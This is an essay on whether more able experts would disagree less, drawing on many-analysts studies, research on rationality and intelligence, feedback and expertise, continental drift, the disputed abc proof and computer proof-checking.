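Roger White, who defends uniqueness, asks us to imagine a pill that makes you believe either a claim or its opposite at random. If your evidence permitted both beliefs, taking the pill would give you a permitted belief as surely as studying the evidence would. White thinks this makes the permissivist's belief arbitrary. Miriam Schoenfield, a permissivist, replies that people have different standards for weighing evidence, such as how much a theory's simplicity should count. Someone who trusts her own standards expects them to lead her to the truth more often than a random pill would. She therefore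 has good reason to study the evidence, even if she accepts that a person with other standards could rationally reach another view.

This matters for the argument from expert disagreement because it affects whether greater ability could bring agreement. If uniqueness is correct, two experts who share all their evidence and still disagree can't both be right about what it supports, and cleverer people might make fewer mistakes of this kind. If Schoenfield is correct, two flawless reasoners with the same evidence could disagree forever. Even if uniqueness is correct, greater ability might not bring agreement, because there might be one correct set of standards that nobody, however clever, knows how to identify.

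Experts can share the same evidence and still disagree about what the data would look like if each theory were true. Their views on this may come partly from private knowledge, such as having seen the managers of retraining schemes pick the best applicants. If experts could put such knowledge into words, some of their disputes might end without anyone becoming more intelligent.

### Many teams with one dataset

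Several research groups have measured how closely people's findings agree when they analyse the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams with 61 analysts in total examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, using the same records of 2,053 players and more than 3,000 referees.

The teams expressed their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that skin tone makes no difference, and the median result, 1.31, means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

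These figures make the teams look more divided than they were. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were extremely imprecise, and without them the range is 0.89 to 1.71. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Two teams arrived at 1.28, but only one result was significant, because the uncertainty around them differed.

Expertise explained little of the spread. Among the nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and estimates varied by about the same amount in both groups. The median estimate was 1.31 for teams whose methods other analysts rated highly and 1.28 for teams with lower ratings. Team leaders' initial beliefs were not significantly related to their results, although with 29 teams only a fairly strong relationship would have shown up.

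At four points in the project, the leaders also rated how likely they thought the effect was. Their ratings varied more when they submitted their final analyses than before they saw any data. After the teams discussed one another's work, the ratings were closer together than at the start. In the discussion, analysts noticed that some teams had adjusted for each player's club and league, though the data gave only his current club and the red cards came from his whole career. Discussing methods therefore seems to have done more to bring the analysts' beliefs together than working separately on the same data.

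Other fields have had similar results. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in science, describes a project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams prepared the data in the same way, and these differences affected their conclusions.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues investigated why such results vary. They gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every participant who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found, so nobody needed a striking result to publish.

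The teams produced estimates from 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect of immigration, 17% showed a significant positive effect, and most of the rest showed no clear effect. Of the 89 conclusions the teams submitted, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 said that the data couldn't test it. Two conclusions picked at random would differ about 55% of the time. The teams also interpreted numbers differently, since the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

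Breznau and his colleagues recorded 107 decisions that several teams had made, along with the teams' expertise and attitudes to immigration. Together, these left 95% of the variation in estimates unexplained, and the researchers' characteristics accounted for at most 1.2%. The 95% is somewhat misleading because it includes differences between models that a single team ran. For differences between teams, the unexplained share was 82%. Only 71 teams reported numbers, so Breznau and his colleagues could test only a few combinations of decisions at a time and may have missed some that mattered. Also, 83% of the participants had taught data analysis, which made it hard to compare experts with novices.

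In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose between different measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, covering areas such as pensions, healthcare and unemployment. Immigration might well make people less willing to pay for unemployment benefits without changing their views on pensions, so two teams that reported opposite effects could both be right.

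In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but say they aimed to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence of the study as a picture of how research works, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was about facts. The red-card question was much more specific, and no team studying it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The two projects differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that some of the immigration teams' disagreement would have disappeared if they had first agreed on which question to answer.

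## Whether more able experts agree more

In the study of red cards in football, the teams with the strongest statistical credentials disagreed about as much as the others, but the study covered only one question and 29 teams. Psychologists have far more evidence on how ability affects people's answers, because for decades they have given reasoning problems to students whose test scores they know.

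### Judging an answer by who gives it

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suggested that the better people understand a sound principle of reasoning, the more readily they will accept it. People who accept a rule after someone explains it had probably misunderstood it before, but if people understand a rule and still reject it, the rule may be wrong for the problem at hand.

Slovic and Tversky studied a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. You first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. You then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million the first time and the 10% chance of $5 million the second time. This breaks a rule of standard decision theory, the independence axiom, because the first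 pair of options is the second pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to both. Slovic and Tversky showed participants the arguments for and against the axiom. The participants found Allais's argument against it at least as convincing as the argument for it, and showed little tendency to change their choices to fit the axiom.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West later applied the principle to differences between people. They argued that if abler and more reflective students favour one answer to a disputed problem, that is evidence for the answer. Their argument relies on an old finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Abler people are right more often on problems whose answers nobody disputes, which suggests that the answers they favour on disputed problems are more likely to be right too.

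One of their problems was the four-card selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 3. The right choice is the A and the 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could.

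The table gives results for several problems. Ability mostly means total score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. A positive correlation means that more able students came closer to the textbook answer.

| Problem | Link with ability among students |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe, or the reverse | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| Four-card selection task | 0.39 |
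| Weighing a large survey against one vivid anecdote | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Judging a decision by what was known at the time and not by how it turned out | 0.17 |
| Judging arguments without favouring one's own side | about zero |
| Newcomb's problem | none found |
| Working out the chance of a rare disease after a positive test | abler students further from the textbook answer |

Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that people who are better at solving new problems also tend to score higher on measures of rational thinking. But Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, describe seven studies in which a large number of biases were unrelated to ability.

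Some of these exceptions depend on how the experimenter presents the problem. According to *What intelligence tests miss*, an article published by the British Psychological Society, many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Someone who reads both that a treatment will save 200 of 600 people and that it will let 400 die can notice that the descriptions are equivalent, but someone who reads only one has nothing to compare it with. Experts in a long dispute have opponents who can point out the other description, so these biases may affect them less. Favouring one's own side is more worrying because intelligence barely predicts it among students and it is the bias most likely to keep a dispute going.

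Newcomb's problem would be an ideal case for the principle, since philosophers disagree about which answer is rational. But Stanovich and West later listed it among the problems on which ability made no difference, citing their own 1999 study and a 2002 study by Maggie Toplak and Stanovich, so the principle supports neither answer. Decision theorists lean towards taking both boxes, but they differ from students in training as well as in ability.

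The disease problem shows how the principle can mislead. One person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test always detects it but also wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people chosen at random, about one will have a true positive result and about 50 a false one, so a person who tests positive has roughly a 2% chance of being ill. Yet students who put this chance above 90% had higher ability scores than those who put it below 10%. Stanovich and West thought such results might mean that psychologists were applying the wrong standard, and some philosophers dispute the standard for problems of this kind. In this version, though, counting the people gives 2%, so the abler students seem more likely to have shared a mistake.

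Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objects that there is little evidence that anyone can use the principle to choose between rival standards of reasoning. The disease problem supports his objection. The principle is most convincing when other grounds already favour the answer, and much less convincing when the answer is still disputed.

Even when ability leads people towards the right answer, it may not make them agree more. Suppose 10% of an average group and 40% of a more able one solve the selection task, and everyone else makes the same mistake. Two people picked at random would disagree 18% of the time in the average group and 48% of the time in the more able one. Disagreement starts to fall only when more than half have the right answer. On a very hard question, a moderate increase in ability could therefore divide people who had agreed on a mistake. They may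 not stay divided if the answer is easy to demonstrate, and groups who discuss the selection task do much better than people working alone.

### Intelligence and agreement with economists

Earlier work had found that education was by far the best predictor of whether a member of the public shared the economic beliefs of the average economist. Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller suspected that education was partly a proxy for intelligence. They tested this in *Intelligence makes people think like economists* (2010) with data from the General Social Survey, a large American poll that asks about the economy and includes a short test of verbal ability. When they controlled for test scores, the estimated effect of education fell sharply, and intelligence became the strongest predictor.

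Jarrett (2010) reports in *Higher intelligence associated with "thinking like an economist"* that intelligence has more than double the effect of education on agreement with economists, assuming schooling cannot raise IQ. If schooling can raise IQ, the effect of intelligence is still larger, but by less. A short verbal test of intelligence also rewards reading, and people who read a lot may have picked up economists' opinions that way.

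Caplan and Miller conclude that their result is another reason to think economists are right where they disagree with the public. Their argument relies on the same principle as Stanovich and West's and has the same weaknesses. Caplan and Miller accept a limit proposed by Shane Frederick, who studies decision-making. He thinks it is wise to follow abler people on financial questions, but that Einstein's preference for apples doesn't help you choose between an apple and an orange. Many economic opinions involve both kinds of question.

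Politics could also explain why able people agree with economists. A blog post by Caplan with the same title, *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists*, quotes a review which found that economic conservatism goes with higher scores on ability tests and social conservatism with lower ones. Caplan counts this as support. But able people could tend to favour free markets for some other reason, such as their prospects in a market economy, and that outlook could lead them to agree with economists on trade and regulation.

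The bigger problem here is that Caplan and Miller compared the public with the average economist. Their result suggests that ability brings people closer to a professional consensus where one exists, but it doesn't show that the most able economists agree with one another on the questions that divide their profession.

### Temperament among psychologists

In *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement among psychologists. They sent survey invitations to 278,692 e-mail addresses of people who had published in psychology journals, and 7,973 people, mostly academics, completed the survey. Participants used a 0–100 slider to give their positions on 16 controversial themes, such as whether human thought would be unrecognisable without language, whether personality is stable through life, and whether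 the key to behaviour lies in biology.

Psychologists agreed fairly well on some themes. Most thought rational self-interest is a poor model of human behaviour (the average position was 28). But they split into opposing groups over whether things like short-term memory really exist or are only theoretical constructs.

Participants also filled in questionnaires about how they think. Tolerance of ambiguity, a liking for loosely structured problems that may have no clear solution, was the trait linked to the most themes. Psychologists who scored higher on it were less likely to accept rational self-interest as a model (a correlation of −0.18), to think that constructs such as working memory exist (−0.15) or to find computers a useful analogy for the mind (−0.13). They were more likely to prefer explanations that consider several mental processes together (0.12).

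These differences might arise only because people with different temperaments choose different specialities. To check, Sulik and colleagues calculated how similar every pair of researchers was in their traits, their positions on the themes, and their areas, methods and topics of research. Pairs with similar traits tended to have similar positions, with a correlation of 0.10. The link remained when the researchers controlled for area, method and topic, with a standardised size of 0.022, compared with 0.046 for similarity of methods, 0.026 for area and 0.008 for topic. Temperament was therefore about as closely related to psychologists' positions as their research area was. Traits were also detectably linked to what people published and cited, but this link was tiny compared with the one for research area.

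Even the strongest correlation between a single trait and a theme is weak. At 0.18, it means that differences in tolerance of ambiguity account for about 3% of the variation in opinion on rational self-interest. A psychologist who is one standard deviation more tolerant than average scores only about four points lower on the 100-point scale. Sulik and colleagues reply that larger effects would be surprising within one field, since an earlier study that ranged from physics to anthropology found correlations of only 0.28 to 0.38 between personality and similar commitments. That is reasonable, but these traits still leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

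The causes are also uncertain, since years of working with messy social data might make someone more tolerant of ambiguity. The response rate was 3%, participants rated their own traits, and Sulik and colleagues chose the themes because they expected psychologists to disagree about them.

None of the questionnaires tested ability. Tolerance of ambiguity is part of temperament, and Sulik and colleagues do not suggest that people with particular traits do worse science. The closest they came to measuring ability was asking people how easily they can picture and rotate shapes, a skill related to mathematical aptitude. Psychologists who said they do this easily were somewhat more likely to favour quantitative and universal explanations.

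The survey therefore can't show whether more able psychologists agree more. It does suggest that raising everyone's ability would leave one source of disagreement in place, though apparently a small one. Some traits may also give people different evidence. Earlier studies found that cognitive scientists' views on whether mental images play a real part in thinking were related to how vivid their own images were. A researcher who thinks in vivid pictures has experience that a colleague without them lacks, and greater ability wouldn't remove this difference.

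### Reflection and training among philosophers

In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, Nick Byrd used reflection tests, a measure closer to ability. These tests contain problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Scores on the original three-question test correlate at about 0.44 with SAT scores, so such tests measure ability to some extent, along with willingness to check one's first thought.

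Byrd ran two studies with a total of 1,299 people, some of them philosophers. People who did better on tests of reflection were more likely to prefer atheism to theism and to accept harming one person to save several in trolley cases. Most links between reflection and philosophical opinions disappeared when he controlled for factors such as numeracy, personality, philosophical training, age and gender. A few remained, including the links to disbelief in God and to the view that science reveals how the world really is.

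Most philosophers hold both of these views, so on these questions more reflective philosophers tend to agree more. Controlling for numeracy may also have hidden part of the effect, because numeracy is part of ability. But the links that remained don't extend to most of the questions Byrd studied, and they don't suggest that the most reflective philosophers are moving towards a general consensus.

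Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training makes philosophers' judgements more stable. In a 2012 study, they gave moral puzzles in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as the other groups' answers, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that making participants pause to reflect did not reduce the effect, and that philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues were no less susceptible to it.

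These results concern expertise, which may not have the same effects as ability. They also come from short hypothetical cases, where people may rely more on quick intuitions than they would in work that takes years. But the philosophers, who had plenty of training and presumably above-average ability, were still influenced by something they would all regard as irrelevant.

### The narrow range of ability among experts

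A strong objection to drawing conclusions from studies of experts is that experts differ less in ability than the general population does, since almost everyone in a university department is much cleverer than average. This can hide the effect of ability, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. For example, if nearly all the players in a basketball league are very tall, height will do little to predict who scores most, even though it matters enormously for getting into the league.

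A formula gives the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation between ability and some outcome in the whole population, and let u be the group's standard deviation in ability divided by the population's. The correlation within the group is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose r is 0.5, so ability accounts for 25% of the variation in the outcome and other factors for 75%. In a group whose spread of ability is 40% of the population's, u is 0.4. The variation due to ability shrinks to 0.25 × 0.4², or 0.04, while the rest stays at 0.75. Ability then accounts for 0.04 out of 0.79, or about 5%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.22.

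Researchers would usually detect a correlation of 0.5 with about 30 people, but they need about 150 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.22. With 48 people, the number of decision theorists in the 2020 PhilPapers results, they would miss it about two times in three. The survey's comparison of leading philosophy departments with the whole profession could also miss an effect of ability, because both groups consist of academics who passed through much the same selection. Ability may still matter a good deal even if elite philosophers appear no more united than their colleagues.

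The objection about restriction of range also applies to research on students. A reader commenting on *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (lukeprog, 2011) quotes Stanovich and West's own caveat that university samples contain too many people of average and above-average ability. But restriction of range cannot turn a strong relationship into none. A correlation of 0.05 in a group with 40% of the normal spread implies only about 0.12 in the population. Several of the correlations between intelligence and favouring one's own side were zero, and they remain zero after correcting for the restricted range.

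The formula assumes that the group was selected for ability alone and that ability has the same effect at every level. Academic careers violate the first assumption, because universities also reward persistence and originality. Someone with less ability may have needed more of both to get the same job, which could hide a benefit of ability or make it look like a disadvantage. The second assumption matters even more for amplified researchers, whose ability would be outside the range anyone has studied.

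### Extending a trend beyond the present range

Suppose 60% of a group of experts favour one answer, and each additional 15 points of IQ multiplies the odds of favouring it by 1.65. Among experts with 6 points more, about 65% would favour it. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a survey would need more than 1,600 people in each group, which is close to the total number of philosophers who completed the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Yet if the trend continued, 92% of people 60 points above the first group would favour the answer, and the chance that two people in the same group disagree would fall from 48% to 15%.

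An effect of ability on agreement that is too small to notice among today's experts could therefore produce near-consensus among much abler people. This is the best reason to doubt that persistent disagreement among today's experts is strong evidence of how much abler people would disagree.

The same survey results would also fit a less hopeful explanation, in which perhaps 30% of the experts reject the answer because of temperament, values or different priors, and greater ability would not change their minds. Support could still rise from 60% to 65% over the first few points of IQ, but it would never pass 70%, and pairwise disagreement would stay at 0.42 or above. These two possibilities would be hard to distinguish with any survey of existing experts.

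It is also unclear what an extra 60 IQ points would mean. IQ scores express how rare a person's performance is among people of the same age, and test makers have almost nobody to test when calibrating scores above about 160. A much higher score would indicate how rare such a person would be in the present population, but not how they would think.

Much more able experts would also come up with new answers. When Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in 1957, he gave physicists a new option and added to their disagreement. A trend in support for today's answers leaves out future ones, which might win everyone over or start new camps.

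## Feedback and how scientific disputes end

Opponents of a new theory are more likely to accept it if something other than expert opinion can show whether it is right. How much this feedback helps depends on how fast, clear and frequent it is, how independent it is of the experts' opinions, and how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

Weather forecasters do well on all of these. A forecaster who gives tomorrow a 30% chance of rain knows within a day whether it rained, and nobody will argue with her about what counts as rain. One wet day doesn't show that she was wrong, but she makes hundreds of forecasts a year, and if it rains on 60% of the days to which she gave 30%, those forecasts were too low. Her forecast can't affect the weather. Mistakes embarrass her enough to make her want to improve, but she survives them and can keep learning. Nobody could learn from a fatal mistake, which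 is what Benson-Tilsen expects a first failure with general AI to be.

An economist who helps design a national pension reform may wait thirty years for the results. Many other things will have changed by then, and he will probably get only one attempt.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments like the forecaster's "kind". As *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises his distinction, people in a kind environment get accurate and reliable feedback, while people in a "wicked" one get no feedback or misleading feedback. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later paper in which Hogarth and his colleagues distinguished the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it. If the two don't match, people can get good feedback while learning and still make bad judgements when they apply what they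 learned. For example, some early signs of infection in premature babies are the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who learned only on adult wards could badly misjudge a premature baby's condition.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's most striking example of a wicked environment. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease. His feedback was frequent and clear, and it repeatedly seemed to confirm his skill, but it wasn't independent of his own actions.

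Feedback can also reinforce two conflicting opinions at once. Suppose 80% of all applicants to a college would graduate if it admitted them. One admissions officer trusts interviews and another trusts essays, but neither method predicts who will graduate. Each officer sees 80% of the chosen students graduate and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. After twenty years, both have a long record of success that seems to support their method, so the feedback gives them no reason to agree.

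Daniel Kahneman spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses get things right. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. In their view, people can develop trustworthy intuitions only if their environment contains reliable cues and they have enough opportunity to learn them. A fire commander has attended many fires, and a building probably shows signs before it collapses. A stock trader lacks such cues because a stock's price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

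James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on expertise by occupation in 1992. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The occupations in which people did well tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback.

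Good performance among experts is related to agreement but doesn't guarantee it. In later work, Shanteau collected correlations between the judgements of different experts in the same occupation. They were about 0.95 for weather forecasters, 0.40 for clinical psychologists and 0.32 for stockbrokers. But livestock judges, who were on his list of good performers, reached only about 0.50.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Auditors, for instance, may assess unpaid bills reliably but signs of fraud much less reliably. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Physicists who agree about Bell tests but disagree about what quantum mechanics means fit this pattern, since skill at predicting experimental results may not help them choose an interpretation.

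Greater ability would probably bring agreement on questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to recognise. Even one exceptional person can quickly convince the others. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, but the others could see that an idea was right once someone led them through it. Similarly, one creativity test asks for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people think of "sky", but everyone accepts it.

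### Why some fields agree quickly

Kahneman and Klein wrote about individual judgement. In *Why the Social Sciences Won't Become High-Consensus, Rapid-Discovery Science* (1994), the sociologist Randall Collins asked why whole fields reach agreement. Social scientists also do experiments and use mathematics, so these practices alone don't explain why natural scientists agree.

Collins answered that natural scientists inherit a chain of instruments. One generation builds telescopes or air pumps, the next modifies them, and each modification tends to reveal new phenomena, which others with the same equipment can reproduce. Researchers gain more by pursuing the next discovery than by continuing an old argument, so they treat the last result as settled and build on it. Philosophers have no such instruments and make their names by opposing one another. Collins thought such a field had room for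 roughly three to six rival schools at a time.

Stephen Cole, another sociologist, had already found evidence that seems to contradict this. In *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983), he compared how much researchers in different fields agreed about recent work and about who had contributed most. He found no systematic difference between the natural and social sciences. In an experiment that he and two colleagues published in 1981, a second set of reviewers judged 150 grant proposals in chemistry, physics and economics that the US National Science Foundation had already considered. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the funding decisions, compared with about half if each proposal had been decided by a coin toss. The physicists and chemists did not agree with each other noticeably more than the economists did.

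But Cole was measuring agreement at the research frontier, which he distinguished from the core of knowledge that a field teaches its students. Physics textbooks mostly contained old results that nobody disputed, while sociology textbooks cited mainly recent research. Collins also thought that consensus forms behind the frontier, so his view and Cole's conflict less than they seem to. Reviewers of grant proposals are also guessing which projects will succeed, not judging whether a finished result is true. If Cole was right, natural scientists have no general talent for agreement, because they disagree about new work as much as anyone. Something that happens later ends many of their disputes.

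### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together. The same fossil reptiles occur on both sides of the South Atlantic, and ancient ice sheets left traces in places that are now hot.

Most geologists rejected the idea, especially in North America, and they had good reasons. Nobody knew of a force that could push continents through the solid ocean floor. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that put Greenland's westward movement at many metres a year, when the true figure is a couple of centimetres. His opponents explained the fossils with land bridges that had later sunk, but continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean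 floor.

A few able geologists did accept drift. Alexander du Toit had studied the rocks of South Africa and travelled to South America to compare them with the rocks there. Arthur Holmes suggested around 1930 that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth might carry the continents. Both were largely right, but neither could persuade the majority, since nobody could yet observe what Holmes proposed.

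The new evidence came from ships. After the Second World War, oceanographers towed magnetometers across the oceans and found stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism on the sea floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained how moving sea floor could produce them. Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals turned his paper down. Molten rock rises at a ridge in mid-ocean, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves away on both sides. The field reverses at irregular intervals, which geologists were working out separately from lava on land. A reversal should therefore show up at a distance of

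distance from the ridge = speed of the sea floor × time since the reversal

In the 1960s geologists dated the last reversal of the Earth's magnetic field to about 700,000 years ago. If the sea floor on each side of a ridge moves 4.5 centimetres a year, the matching boundary between magnetic stripes should be about 32 kilometres from the ridge on both sides. At a slower ridge, where the sea floor moves 1 centimetre a year, it should be 7 kilometres away. If the speed at a ridge is roughly constant, it determines the position of every stripe, so a single adjustable number has to match a long and irregular pattern on both sides of the ridge.

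Early in 1966, Walter Pitman of the Lamont Geological Observatory near New York examined a recording that the research ship *Eltanin* had made across a ridge in the South Pacific. The pattern was almost perfectly symmetrical and matched the dates from land. Many of his colleagues changed their minds within months, although Maurice Ewing, the observatory's director, had long opposed drift. Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, then used earthquakes to show that the faults between ridge segments slipped in the direction J. Tuzo Wilson had predicted from sea-floor spreading. A simple offset of the ridge would have produced slip in the opposite direction. Wilson himself had opposed drift until around 1960. By the early 1970s most earth scientists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that grew out of this work.

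The geologists of 1967 were no cleverer than those of 1965, and many were the same people. This is strong evidence that a lack of information had kept them from agreeing. Ability still mattered, since somebody had to realise that the magnetic stripes on the seafloor could be used to test seafloor spreading, but Vine and Matthews would have had no stripes to explain without the ships' surveys.

The geologists also accepted that continents move before they had resolved their main objection, which was that they didn't agree on a mechanism. The stripes fitted the theory so closely that geologists began to treat the missing mechanism as a question to study rather than a reason to reject it. Earth scientists still debate how much different forces contribute to plate movement and when it began. Jeffreys never accepted the theory, though by his death in 1989 earth scientists were already measuring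 the movement of continents directly from space.

### A disputed proof in mathematics

Anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof line by line, without waiting for new observations, so mathematics has perhaps the strictest standard of any field. The dispute over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture has nevertheless lasted since 2012.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, counting each only once, and call the result r. Usually r is larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 11, 3 and 5, and r is 330. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are only 3, 5 and 2, so r is 30, much smaller than 128. According to the conjecture, such exceptions are rare in an exact sense. For any number e above zero, however small, only finitely many cases have

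c > r^(1 + e)

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University, a respected number theorist, posted four long papers in 2012 that he said proved the abc conjecture. They rely on a framework he developed, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Scientific American's *Math Mystery* reports that even the people closest to his speciality couldn't follow the papers. Ivan Fesenko, who later became one of his strongest supporters, was at first "bewildered". Gerd Faltings, who had supervised Mochizuki's doctorate, was among those who criticised him for not explaining his ideas more clearly, according to Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*.

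In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days with Mochizuki in Kyoto and left convinced that his proof had a gap. They placed it at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which Mochizuki derives from Theorem 3.11. Mochizuki replied that they had merged objects that his theory must keep separate. Scholze won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, later that year, so a lack of ability on either side is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

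Two years later, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, with Mochizuki as its chief editor, announced that it would publish the papers. In *Latest on abc*, a post on his blog, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit noted how odd it was for a major journal to publish an important proof that experts had publicly called flawed. Scholze said his judgement hadn't changed, and the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most specialists regard the conjecture as still open and the theory as flawed, and hardly any of them want to talk about it.

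Joshi (2025) has since taken a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and that Joshi's own papers supply what is missing. In Joshi's view, Scholze and Stix noticed a real problem but were wrong to conclude that nobody could repair it. His argument has not brought the other two sides together.

### What a computer could settle

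Mathematicians can now get feedback from computers. They can write a proof in a language called Lean, in enough detail for a small program to check every step against basic axioms. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how the method grew out of an earlier dispute. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that spheres can't be packed more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales started a project in 2003 to have a computer check the proof, and finished it in 2014.

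Checking can now be much faster. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof within about a day, using several independent checking programs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, no human could read a proof of that length. People still had to check that the code stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly, but that takes far less work than following the proof.

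Nobody has been able to do the same for Mochizuki's proof. Project LANA, an international group led from ZEN University in Japan, is trying to translate his theory into Lean while remaining neutral. It issued an interim report in July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group is still suspending judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture. Many members can't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. They say the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations that Mochizuki treats as equivalent are equivalent. They can't yet tell whether the proof has a gap or they don't understand the theory well enough.

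Woit, by contrast, concludes outright in *Various and Sundry* that the group has found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix said there was one.

Mochizuki has his own formalisation project, and in a reply to critics he calls Lean-style formalisation an important goal (Mochizuki 2025). But in *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki 2026), he describes the code as "skeletal" and still early in the first of five stages. He considers his logic simple, and values Lean less for checking it than for communicating it to people who misread him.

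The computer can't settle the dispute until somebody writes the code, which requires knowing what the papers mean, and the two sides disagree about that. If a complete version passed the checker with nothing assumed except the standard axioms, the critics would have to accept the proof. A failure would be less decisive, because if Project LANA gave up on Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki could say that its members had misunderstood him, as he said of Scholze and Stix. Still, each year without the code should make an outsider somewhat more doubtful, particularly now that mathematicians have formalised much longer proofs. Fischer's opponents could see that his moves were good once he had led them through his reasoning. Mochizuki has convinced a small circle this way, but after fourteen years he hasn't convinced most of his field.

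### Two theories of consciousness

Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness tried to create feedback by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would count. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene has helped to develop, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect to find these strong interactions mainly at the back of the brain.

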